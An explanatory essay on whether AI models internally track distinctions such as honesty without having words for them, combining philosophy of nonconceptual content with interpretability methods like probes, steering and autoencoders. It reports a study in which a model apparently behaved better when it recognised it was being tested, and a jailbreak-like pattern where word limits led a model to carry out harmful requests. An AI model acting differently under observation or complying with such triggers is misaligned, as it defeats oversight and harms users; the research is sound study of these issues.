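# Whether AI models track behavioural distinctions they have no names for

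## What it means to track a distinction without a name or a concept for it

A person with ordinary colour vision can see that two paint chips in very similar shades of red differ, but will answer "red" for both when asked their colour. Philosophers who discuss the case call the shades red27 and red29. The person has no such labels and responds to a difference they cannot put into words.

A distinction here is a difference between two kinds of case, such as honest and dishonest answers. A system tracks a distinction when it has an internal state that varies with the distinction and affects what the system does. An AI model may track a distinction for which it has no word, or for which it has a word that it never connects with the distinction. Honesty is the most important example. A chat system may have an internal state that varies with whether its answers are honest and shapes those answers,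 even though the system never describes any of them as dishonest. If so, asking the system is a poor way to find out whether it tracks honesty, and researchers have to examine its internal states.

Most of the evidence concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Developers feed it enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the result a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training on a narrower set of examples, called fine-tuning, turns it into a chat model that acts as an assistant. While either kind of model processes an input, its layers compute long lists of numbers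 called activations. The weights stay fixed between inputs but the activations change with every word, so the activations are the natural place to look for a state that varies with a distinction. Researchers read information from the activations with simple classifiers called linear probes. They also alter the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes, which they call steering.

### Having no name and having no concept

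A model can be without a name for what it tracks in three ways, and they call for different experiments.

A model may have no words at all. Othello-GPT, for example, learned only from records of board-game moves and outputs only moves, so it has no name for anything.

A model may have a word for a distinction it tracks and not apply it. A chat model's training text contains a great deal about honesty, and the model can define the term on request. It could still have an internal state that varies with the honesty of its own answers but has no connection with its use of the word "honest". People can also fail to apply words they know to a difference they respond to. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, recounts experiments in which the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found the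 girl in the retouched photograph more attractive but could not say why. They generally could not point to any specific difference between the pictures, although they knew what "pupil" and "larger" mean.

A model may also track a distinction that no human language has a word for. Training favours whatever differences in the input help with prediction, and people may not have noticed the same ones. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, accept that some of the internal features that models learn will match no human concept. Even a model that was perfect at describing itself could not name such a distinction unless somebody gave it a new word.

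Some cases fall in between. If researchers remove every mention of a topic from the training text, the resulting model has a vocabulary but was never trained on the word for that topic, even though human languages have one.

Lacking a word for something is also less limiting than lacking a concept of it. A concept is a mental or computational item that its owner can apply to new cases and combine with other concepts in thought. Someone who notices that a colleague always goes quiet before disagreeing can expect the habit in the next meeting, wonder whether the colleague's brother has it too, and plan around it. That person has a concept of the habit, even without a name for it. It is also possible to have a word without the concept, as when a child repeats "inflation" from the evening news without understanding it.

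The size of the gap depends on what having a concept requires, and philosophers disagree widely about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) describes a range of views. On the most minimal view, anyone who can tell Fs from non-Fs has the concept of an F. A richer view also requires appreciating the grounds for judging something to be an F. The most demanding view also requires being able to justify and defend that judgement. On the minimal view, the person with the paint chips already has a concept of red27, and tracking a distinction without a concept of it is hardly possible. Anyone who claims that a model has, or lacks, the concept of deception therefore needs to say which view they are using.

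### Content without concepts

Philosophers discuss tracking without concepts in terms of nonconceptual content, which is what a state represents when its bearer need not have the concepts used to describe it. Gareth Evans introduced the notion into analytic philosophy in 1982. Those who hold the opposing view argue that a description of someone's belief should be faithful to how that person takes the world to be, which depends on the concepts the person has. The description should therefore use only those concepts. For example, it would be wrong to describe a belief that the car is in the driveway in the vocabulary of particle physics. Defenders of nonconceptual content agree that the description should be faithful, but deny that concepts determine everything about how a creature takes the world to be.

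Evans also supplied the best-known mark of conceptual thought, the generality constraint. Someone who can think "a is F" can also think "b is F" and "a is G", for other things and properties they can think about. For example, a person who can think that the doctor's answer was dishonest and that the lawyer's answer was long can also think that the lawyer's answer was dishonest and that the doctor's was long. Evans argued that such a thought uses two separable abilities, thinking of the particular thing and knowing what it is to be F, and that each can be used in other thoughts. Philosophers disagree about how widely these abilities must recombine. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for Evans's strong version of the constraint and offers a new argument for a weaker one. A state that worked only for a single subject and a single predicate would presumably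 fail both versions.

The paint chips are part of the most discussed argument for nonconceptual content. Evans doubted that anyone has as many colour concepts as shades they can tell apart. Christopher Peacocke developed this point into a theory in which experience is finer-grained than the perceiver's concepts. In his theory, a theorist describes the content of a visual experience by going through every point around the perceiver that vision can resolve and saying whether a surface occupies it and, if so, what the surface's orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation are. The experience is correct if the real surroundings fit this description. The perceiver can have the experience without any of the concepts the theorist uses to describe it.

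John McDowell replied that the perceiver does have a concept of the shade, which they can express by saying "that shade" with the chip in view. If he is right, concepts are just as fine-grained as experience, because a perceiver can form such a concept for any shade they can see.

One objection to McDowell is that a concept has to remain available for later thought, so somebody with a concept of a shade should be able to recognise it when they see it again. People tell shades apart side by side much more finely than they recognise them after even a short interval. Some of McDowell's allies respond by revising or dropping the recognition requirement, though McDowell himself describes the capacity as recognitional. Heck objects that seeing the colour is what makes it possible to think "that shade", so the thought cannot be what gives the seeing its content. Bill Brewer answers that experiencing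 the sample is itself entertaining a content that includes "that shade", so the relation is not one of cause and effect. McDowell's side needs to show that people must have the concept in order to see the shade. Even if these answers succeed, they show only that people can form a concept for every shade they see, a gap that Annalisa Coliva and José Luis Bermúdez have both pointed out.

The objection from memory also applies fairly well to machines. A network may react to a difference between two inputs without having any state that responds to the same difference in another setting.

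Heck also noticed that "nonconceptual" covers two claims. A state is nonconceptual if its bearer can be in it without possessing the concepts that specify its content. Content is nonconceptual if it is of a different type from the content of a belief, with no concepts among its constituents. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* lists four possible positions, since a philosopher could in principle accept either claim with or without the other. The paint chips directly support only the claim about states. Bermúdez doubts that the two claims can be kept separate, because he sees no good explanation of why beliefs should require concepts and perceptions should not, except that their contents differ. For AI models, the claim about states is the useful one, because an experiment can show that a network is in a certain state while it lacks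 a word for what it registers or fails to recombine it, whereas it is hard to imagine an experiment that would show what the content consists of.

Philosophers also find such states outside perception. Four years before Evans's book appeared, Stich gave the name "subdoxastic" to states that help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. After a few examples, a speaker with no training in grammar can sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical with impressive consistency, but cannot say how. Something in the speaker stores information about the grammar. In experiments by Julesz, viewers looked at two copies of a random pattern of dots, one with each eye. When Julesz moved a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of or behind the rest. Something in the viewers registered the mismatch between the two copies, but they could not say why they believed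 the section was at a different depth.

Stich gave two reasons for refusing to call these states beliefs. First, people can ordinarily report their beliefs when asked, but nobody can report the rules of their grammar this way. Second, beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help someone reach almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Information about the mismatch between the two eyes' images contributes to judgements of depth but is cut off from the viewer's other beliefs.

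Access and inference usually go together in people, but they need not. A later discussion on a philosophy website, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who is conscious of a principle of syntax and believes that Chomsky is mistaken if the principle holds, yet is not disposed to draw the conclusion. That person can report the principle but cannot reason with it, so an investigator who tested only for reports would misjudge what the person can do.

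Infants are a third group of cases. In an experiment by Renée Baillargeon, babies reacted with surprise when a rotating screen seemed to pass through a solid object behind it, which suggests that they represent hidden objects as still existing. If that representation works only inside a mental module for following objects, and cannot enter into thoughts on other subjects, it does not meet Evans's generality constraint, and by his standard the baby represents the object without a concept of it.

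McDowell resists extending this to processes below the level of the person, which he thinks have only "as if" content. His objection is clearly strong against language models, whose activations look more like early visual processing than like anyone's experience. But it also conflicts with the practice of cognitive scientists, who explain vision and grammar by states with content at this level and take those explanations literally.

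### Whether language models represent anything

The philosophical debate assumes that there is a representation to argue about. On the deflationary view of language models, there is none, and the models are fluent only because they have learned which words tend to follow which. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended a version of this view with a thought experiment. A clever octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers, learns the patterns in their signals, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can send a sensible-looking reply about coconuts, but it has no way of connecting the signal with coconuts.

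Millière and Buckner find a fallacy in the simplest argument for the deflationary view, which infers that a network only predicts words because its developers trained it to predict words. A training objective describes what shaped the system, but the resulting mechanism has to be investigated. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, therefore restates the deflationary view as a hypothesis about the mechanism, that the model is a gigantic look-up table pairing inputs with stored outputs. Such a table can return only what was stored in it, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not give the answer to 13 × 12.

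In another test using colour, Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 sixty examples of numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had paired codes and names at random. To check whether the model was remembering real pairs from its training text, the researchers rotated the whole space of colours, which gave every code a new name but preserved the distances and directions between colours. The model then scored 36%. The rotated pairs are unlikely to have been published anywhere, so the model probably could not have memorised them. The scores are low, partly because the marking was strict ("wine" counted as wrong where the expected answer was "dark red"), but the rotation did not lower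 them.

Yetman concludes that representations drive at least some of what language models do, and sets four conditions that together suffice for one. An internal state carries information about some feature. The system can exploit that information. Exploiting it enables behaviour towards the feature that holds up under small changes of circumstance. And the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind the behaviour. Information here has its technical sense:

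I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The entropy H(X) measures how widely probability is spread over the possible values of X, and H(X|Y) measures the spread that remains once Y is known. If X is whether an answer is honest and Y is the activation of some part of a network, the difference H(X) − H(X|Y) is zero when the two are independent and positive when the activation reduces uncertainty about honesty. Yetman takes no position on whether such representations amount to concepts.

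Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make the broadest case for representation. They collect five conditions from rival philosophical theories and argue that language models satisfy every one:

- activations carry information about the world
- activations cause the model's outputs
- the model reasons with them in recognisable ways
- their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent
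- a process of selection, in this case training, produced them

For example, probes on the model Llama-2 recover the locations of cities and landmarks and the dates of events. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the same internal features respond to a given concept in English, French and Chinese. The argument is strong because it does not depend on which theory of representation is true. However, Goldstein and Levinstein do not conclude that the models have minds, because beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they judge the data on those dispositions inconclusive.

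Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, urges caution about treating mirrored structure as representation. When language models process colour words, similar colours produce similar activations, so the pattern of activations roughly matches the space of colours that people see. Such matches are easy to find, since any rich structure will match many others. For Williams, a match can ground representation only if the model exploits it, which requires that the model's processing respond to the relations among its activations and that its success depend on how well those relations fit the thing represented.

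There is some evidence on the first. Merullo and colleagues found that adding a single vector to a model's activations changed its answer from a country to that country's capital, from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and from "China" to "Beijing", although this had no effect in 37% of cases. The second is harder. People write about turquoise and navy in related ways, so the statistics of text mirror the space of colours. If a model's internal states match both, the model may be using only the match with the text, and the match with the colours would be a side effect. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and the news has not yet spread. A model that still answers "Warsaw" names the wrong capital but correctly predicts what people write. For Williams, whether the model's task is to name capitals or to predict text depends on what its training reinforced. Base models learn only from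 which words are probable. Fine-tuning also uses human ratings, and Millière and Buckner report an argument that this selects internal states for factual accuracy. Williams concludes that text-only models may well represent the real world, but that this remains an empirical question.

Part of the disagreement is about what "feature" refers to. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that researchers use the word both for something inside a network and for a property of the input or the world. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. Williams's doubt is about the content of the colour-word activations, since nobody disputes that the activations themselves exist. The same doubt arises in practice with honesty. A probe may find a vehicle that separates a researcher's honest examples from the dishonest ones, but the content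 may be confident wording or something else that happened to differ between the two sets. Millière and Buckner describe a failure of this type. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, but the probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, which showed that they had not picked up truth in general.

Millière and Buckner add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Suppose flies, and occasionally bees, trigger a certain state in a frog's brain. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents flies-or-bees and is never mistaken. The usual remedy is to appeal to the state's function. It represents flies because evolution selected it for dealing with flies. In a network, training takes the place of evolution. When the model makes a mistake, researchers can then check whether the internal state has the wrong value,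 correct the value, and see whether the mistake goes away. If it does, that is some evidence that the state was misrepresenting the case.

Beckmann and Queloz extend the argument from representations to concepts. Their main example is a feature that Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in descriptions in different languages, and it responds most strongly only to that bridge, not to other bridges or landmarks. When the researchers amplified it, the model began mentioning the bridge in everything, including its answer to a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's. Beckmann and Queloz hold that such a feature performs a central function of a concept, because it brings the varied appearances of one thing under a single internal item. They also say that a model will not learn to tell two things apart if doing so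 never improves a prediction. A model will therefore track the honesty of answers only if honesty, or something closely tied to it, made a difference during training.

The bridge feature does well on recognition, which makes it more like a concept than a person's fleeting grasp of red27 is. It is less directly relevant to the generality constraint, on which Millière and Buckner review mixed evidence. In tests with artificial datasets, transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) recombined known words within familiar sentence patterns almost perfectly but failed almost completely on new patterns. Later work attributed much of the failure to quirks of the tests, and performance improved significantly once researchers removed them. Other studies have found internal mechanisms that bind attributes to the things they belong to, as recombination would require. The evidence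 has made only one position in this dispute hard to defend, the strict look-up table. There is a good case that models have representations, but the case that they have concepts is weaker, especially if the standard for having a concept is high.

### Five tests

A model may meet one of these standards and miss another, so a single verdict on whether it "knows" that it is being dishonest would leave out most of what researchers could learn. The debate yields five tests that researchers can apply one at a time.

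If a system tracks a distinction, someone who sees only its activations should be able to tell which kind of case it is dealing with. This is the information condition, which Yetman, Goldstein and Levinstein, and Millière and Buckner all include. It is easily met. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate.

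The system should therefore also use the distinction in its behaviour, so that altering the internal state changes what the system does in a way that fits the distinction. A system tracks a distinction when the distinction is both readable from its internal state and used in this way. Nonconceptual states can meet both conditions, and they must, since there would otherwise be little reason to credit them with content. The viewers in Julesz's experiments meet both, because their visual systems register the mismatch between the two eyes' images and they see depth as a result.

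The system should track the distinction across domains. A state that marks dishonest answers about geography should also mark dishonest answers about medicine or about the system's own actions. This test draws on the requirement that someone who has a concept can recognise the same thing again, and on Herrmann and Levinstein's condition for belief-like states in language models, that one decoding method should work in every domain. A nonconceptual state can pass in part, as depth perception does by working on any scene but only within vision.

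The system should be able to combine the distinction with other content. This test comes from the generality constraint and from Stich's point about inference. A system that passes can use the distinction under negation, in conditionals and alongside unrelated ideas, as in the thought that a dishonest answer was also a kind one. On Evans's view, this test separates conceptual from nonconceptual states, so a state that fully passes is conceptual whether or not the system has a word for it.

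Finally, the distinction should be reportable, which is Stich's other mark of belief. Nonconceptual states can give rise to reports indirectly. Hess's subjects said that the girl was more attractive in one photograph than in the other, and the person with the paint chips can say that the two reds differ. But people can say what the state itself registers only if they have a concept for it. A network without language can't pass this test, but that is no evidence about whether it would pass the other four. A chat model can produce fluent remarks about honesty from its training text alone, so its reports count only if they depend on the internal state in question.

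A conceptualist like McDowell would require the last three criteria as well as readability and use. The capacity must be available again after the sample has gone, and it must operate in thought as well as in perception. On the most demanding view, its owner must also be able to give reasons for the judgement, which McDowell ties to language. Others who think concepts must meet the generality constraint could require nothing beyond combination, which would allow a creature without language to have concepts. Someone with the minimal view would require only readability and use, and would say that a network that sorts honest from dishonest answers and acts on the difference already has the concept.

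## How an unnamed distinction is detected inside a model

Researchers usually test whether a distinction can be read from a model's activations by training a linear probe on them. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in Meta's open model Llama-3-8B and six other models.

### Training a probe

The researchers needed passages that expressed ambition and passages that did not. If all the ambitious passages were long or about business, a probe could learn to detect length or business instead. So they took short passages from old books as templates and had a language model write pairs of new passages with the same sentence structure. In one template, a Miss Anstice says firmly that she wants the girls to understand something. In the new passages, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers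 this year, and Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. A language model then checked every label, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one passage showed ambition, which left 11,854 passages. The matching is imperfect, since only Jake's sentence contains a number, and a probe could exploit that difference if it occurred in many pairs.

The researchers then ran each passage through Llama-3-8B, which computes a list of 4,096 activations at every layer for each word or piece of a word. They used either the list for the last word, which reflects everything before it, or the average of the lists for all the words. This list is h, and the label y is 1 if the passage shows ambition and 0 if it does not.

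A common way to fit a probe to such data is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The expression w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, which is the probe's estimate of the probability that the passage shows ambition. Training looks for the weights w and the constant b that make this loss as small as possible over n passages:

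L = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is near zero when p is close to y for every passage, and it grows without limit as p approaches the wrong label for any passage. A computer calculates how a slight change in each of the probe's weights would change the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. The language model's weights do not change.

Abdelwahab and colleagues trained their probes on 70% of the passages, used 10% to check progress and kept 20% for the final test. In Llama-3-8B, the probes that used the last word's activations did much better than chance at every layer, but not before the first layer, where the activations encode only that one word.

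The difference of means is simpler. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, write it as

d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

where μ₊ is the average activation for cases of one kind and μ₋ the average for the other. Dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of 1. If honest answers average (3, 1) on a network with two activations and dishonest answers average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0) and d is (1, 0), so only the first activation matters. The score for a new answer is d·h. This needs no training and works with few examples. Logistic regression usually separates the training examples better, because it takes account of how activations vary together, but that also makes it better at exploiting accidental differences between the two sets.

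AUROC measures a probe's performance without requiring a decision about how high a score counts as a detection. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three dishonest answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The dishonest answer scores higher in five of the six possible dishonest-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

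A detector with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms. For example, flagging 90% of dishonest answers and 5% of honest ones corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. If one answer in a hundred is dishonest, a detector with those rates would flag 90 dishonest answers and 495 honest ones out of 10,000, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

If a probe scores well on new examples from the same source, that shows only that the distinction can be read from the model's activations. Researchers can test whether the distinction is general by training a probe on answers in one domain and trying it in another. Honesty probes often do badly on this test. Trying the probe on negated or conditional sentences gives some evidence of whether the distinction combines with other content. A probe's score does not show whether the model uses the distinction or can report it.

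### Why accuracy needs a baseline

Suppose a probe trained to separate a chat model's honest answers from its dishonest ones is 92% accurate on a test set of 1,000 answers, 900 of which are honest. A program that labels every answer honest would be 90% accurate, so the probe beats it by two percentage points.

The researcher therefore makes a new test set with 500 answers of each kind. The program that always says "honest" now scores 50%, and the probe scores 84%. Next the researcher draws a thousand random directions in the space of activations, chooses the best cut-off for each on the training data, and tests them all. They average 61%, which is above 50% because honest and dishonest answers in the sample also differ in length and topic, and those differences affect so many activations that almost any direction picks up some of them.

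Finally, the researcher trains a classifier that sees only which words each answer contains, and it scores 82%. The researcher had collected dishonest answers by telling the model to lie, and it lied in short sentences with few details. The probe is again ahead by two points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 answers. The model may still register its own dishonesty, but this experiment provides almost no evidence that it does.

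A network computes its activations from the text, so a clever enough reader of the text could work out any information about it that the activations contain. A probe that beats a simple text classifier therefore shows only that the network has extracted some of this information and represented it in a form that a linear classifier can read.

A probe with 4,096 weights can generally sort 1,000 training examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so researchers test it on examples it has not seen. As controls, Abdelwahab and colleagues scrambled either the labels or the model's input words during the probe's training. If a probe does nearly as well after that, its accuracy never depended on what the model computed. They also compressed the activations before training, and probes with fewer than 80 weights still had good accuracy. A probe that small has little capacity to compute ambition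 itself, so the activations probably already contained the information in a simple form.

### Steering and erasure

To test whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers can steer it by adding a vector to the activations:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, settled on α = ±0.6 for writing style because strengths above about 0.75 could make the text repetitive or ungrammatical. Any large enough push changes what a model writes, so the change has to fit the distinction, and a random vector of the same length should not produce it. A vector for honesty, for example, is the wrong one if it makes answers shorter and more cautious but no truer.

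Erasure removes a direction instead. When d has length 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (d·h)d

Erasing the direction d = (1, 0) changes the activation (3, 1) to (0, 1). Every input then has the same score along d, so later layers can get no information from that direction. Erasure therefore tests whether a behaviour depends on a state, whereas steering shows that the state can influence it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic removed internal representations that accompanied a model's recognition that it was being tested, including some associated with the words "fake" and "fictional". Malicious tendencies that had not been visible before could then appear, apparently because recognising the test had made the model behave better.

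When erasure has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the distinction or may hold the same information elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a model that represents cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor in different directions, so that removing one leaves the others. Researchers can train a new probe after each erasure and keep removing directions until no probe beats guessing, but each removal risks damaging something else that shares the direction. Losing the behaviour also does not prove that the information is gone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that most of the methods tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

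Steering can also provide evidence about whether a model can report an internal state. If researchers shift the state while asking the model whether its last answer was honest, and its reply changes to match, the report depends on the state.

### Whose distinction the probe finds

A supervised probe is trained on labelled cases, and whoever writes the labels must already have a name for the distinction, or at least a rule for sorting cases. This makes it an odd tool for finding distinctions that nobody has named. The reliance on labels also makes a successful probe easy to misread, because the model may divide the cases differently from the researcher.

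Suppose a model tracks whether an answer will please the user but not whether it is honest, and most of its dishonest answers are flattering. A probe trained on honesty labels will do well on this model, and steering along the probe's direction will change how many dishonest answers the model gives, so the researcher will report an honesty direction. Flattering but true answers would expose the mistake, because the probe would classify them as dishonest, but the researcher will include such answers only after thinking of flattery as an alternative explanation. Baselines do not help much, because the model does track and use the distinction the probe has found, which is whether an answer will please the user.

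A model might track a distinction that cuts across every category the researcher has thought of. Probes trained on labels for those categories would then miss it, and their repeated failure would look like evidence that the model tracks no such distinction.

### Looking for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search was an early attempt to do without labels. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to find out what a model represents as true without telling the probe which answers are true, and they relied on logic instead. For each yes-or-no question they made two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". Exactly one of the answers is right, so a probe for truth should give the two texts probabilities that add up to 1. Training minimises the average over all questions of

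L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The part before the plus sign is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the rest of the formula penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Burns and colleagues also adjusted the activations of the "yes" texts and the "no" texts separately to give both groups the same average. Otherwise, the probe could have detected only the word "yes". Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about 4% more accurate than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers.

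The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means true, so researchers have to settle that separately. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) identifies a more serious problem. It proves that a probe tracking any division of the questions into two groups can satisfy the loss as well as one tracking truth. For example, if half the questions end with "banana" and half with "shed", a probe can give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 on every banana question, and do the reverse on every shed question. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero, even though the probe ignores whether the answers are right.

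When Farquhar and colleagues added distracting words to prompts at random, a search without labels tended to find the added word instead of the correct answer. A linear probe can do this only if the activations encode that particular combination of word and answer, which they did in these experiments. When a character called Alice gave her opinion in the text, the search could find her opinion instead. Without labels, the method finds whatever is prominent and has the right logical form, and researchers still have to work out what that is. A model's representation of what people would accept as honest might well have the same form as its representation of honesty.

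### Features that nobody can label

A sparse autoencoder makes no assumption about logic. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec

The autoencoder uses weights W_enc and constants b_enc to turn the model's activations h into a long list of feature strengths f, with ReLU replacing negative values with zero. It then reconstructs the activations as ĥ, the sum of the feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength fᵢ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|, where the second term keeps most of the strengths at zero. Nobody specifies the features in advance, so the autoencoder could in principle isolate a distinction that no language has a word for.

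Some autoencoders produce millions of features, far too many for people to examine. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* therefore describes a pipeline in which language models write an explanation for each feature and the researchers score its quality. Because the explanations are in ordinary words, a feature that ordinary vocabulary doesn't cover is likely to get a vague description or a poor score, and someone looking for useful features will pass over it.

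Neat descriptions of features can be unreliable too. Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no evident connection to God. The model may have a category that is wider than God and has no English name, or the dictionary may have grouped unrelated things together. The second possibility is serious because different teams have produced different dictionaries for the same model. A feature without a label deserves more attention if it reappears in separately trained dictionaries and if erasing it changes the model's behaviour in a regular way.

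Some researchers have gone back to the model's individual neurons, which need no separate training. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this work important but warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% figure people were comparing it to. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most and their contribution to the output. Those neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A detector can therefore work without labelled training data, but Shone and Dunlap still had to know they were looking for harmful text when they chose the neurons.

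### Letting the model's own variation choose the axes

Another approach is to study how a model's answers vary when the prompt doesn't ask for variation. Mallavarapu and Gu had a model answer the same prompt 30 times, choosing words randomly enough that the answers differed. They averaged the activations over each answer and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. They kept two directions for each prompt. After that, a language model read text steered to either extreme of a direction and gave the direction a label, such as "formality" or "sarcasm".

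Researchers checked the axes by asking people which aspects of style they would like to control for each prompt. With the model Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the automatic labels matched an aspect people had asked for. When the same analysis used only the text, the match rate was 38.4%, and the differences it found were mostly in length and vocabulary. This is good evidence that the activations organise style in a way that simple measures of the text miss. The match rate for DeepSeek-7B-Chat was only 35.3%, because its main axes had more to do with the structure of the text.

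However, the test favours axes that people already have words for. An axis that corresponded to a real but unnamed difference in style would count as an error. Some of the 27.2% that matched nothing may be axes of this kind, but nobody can tell from the score.

In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) compare what a model's answers mean with the internal mechanisms that produce them. They drew 500 different answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from Qwen3-8B. For each answer, they recorded its meaning and the internal features that contributed to it, using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Answers grouped by meaning often differed in mechanism, and vice versa. The researchers therefore grouped the answers by both, and steering the model with a group's features gave some evidence that the groups reflect real causes. If a model's dishonest answers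 follow the same pattern, what people call "dishonest" may correspond to several distinct categories inside the model.

The most convincing discovery without labels comes from *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, in which Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied how the behaviour of OLMo 2, an open language model, changed after a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each of several hundred user prompts, they took the average activations for the new model's answer and subtracted those for the old model's answer. They did the same with the preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Then they measured how closely the direction of each difference between the models matched the direction of each difference in the training pairs, and clustered the results.

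Some clusters captured dull habits, such as putting titles in bold and replying at length to "Hi". One contained harmful requests that the old model refused and the new model sometimes carried out. These requests came with a harmless instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words. The new model complied with the harmful requests about 7% of the time when they included such an instruction, and almost never otherwise. Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model without the training pairs that their method ranked as most responsible, and the behaviour fell by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%.

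The model treated harmful requests with a word limit differently from those without one before anyone had looked for the difference or named it. Xiao and Aranguri called the result "distractor-triggered compliance", and the retraining showed what had caused the difference. A person still had to look at the cluster and see what its members had in common, so the method works for unnamed distinctions that people can recognise once they see the cases.

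### Translating activations into text

The newest tools turn activations directly into sentences, without a separate labelling step. *LatentQA* describes training a language model, the decoder, to answer open questions about another model's activations. This requires training examples with known answers. For instance, if researchers instruct a model to act as a pirate, they can train the decoder to output a description of that instruction when given the model's activations. They have no such answers for a distinction they do not know about.

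Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. One copy of the model receives an activation h and writes a description z. Another copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. As Anthropic explains in its summary, nobody can check the description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes, so accurate reconstruction has to stand in for accurate description. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

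FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. A description with no information would score 0, and one that allowed perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished systems score between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have led to checkable discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the replies had not. In another test, when the model was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse and converted the edit into a steering vector, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

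But the translator also produces false details. Given a passage about a dynasty, it may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when such details are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring words. These errors make readings about honesty hard to judge, because "The model is considering whether to mislead the user" could be correct or could be a plausible elaboration of a passage about trust.

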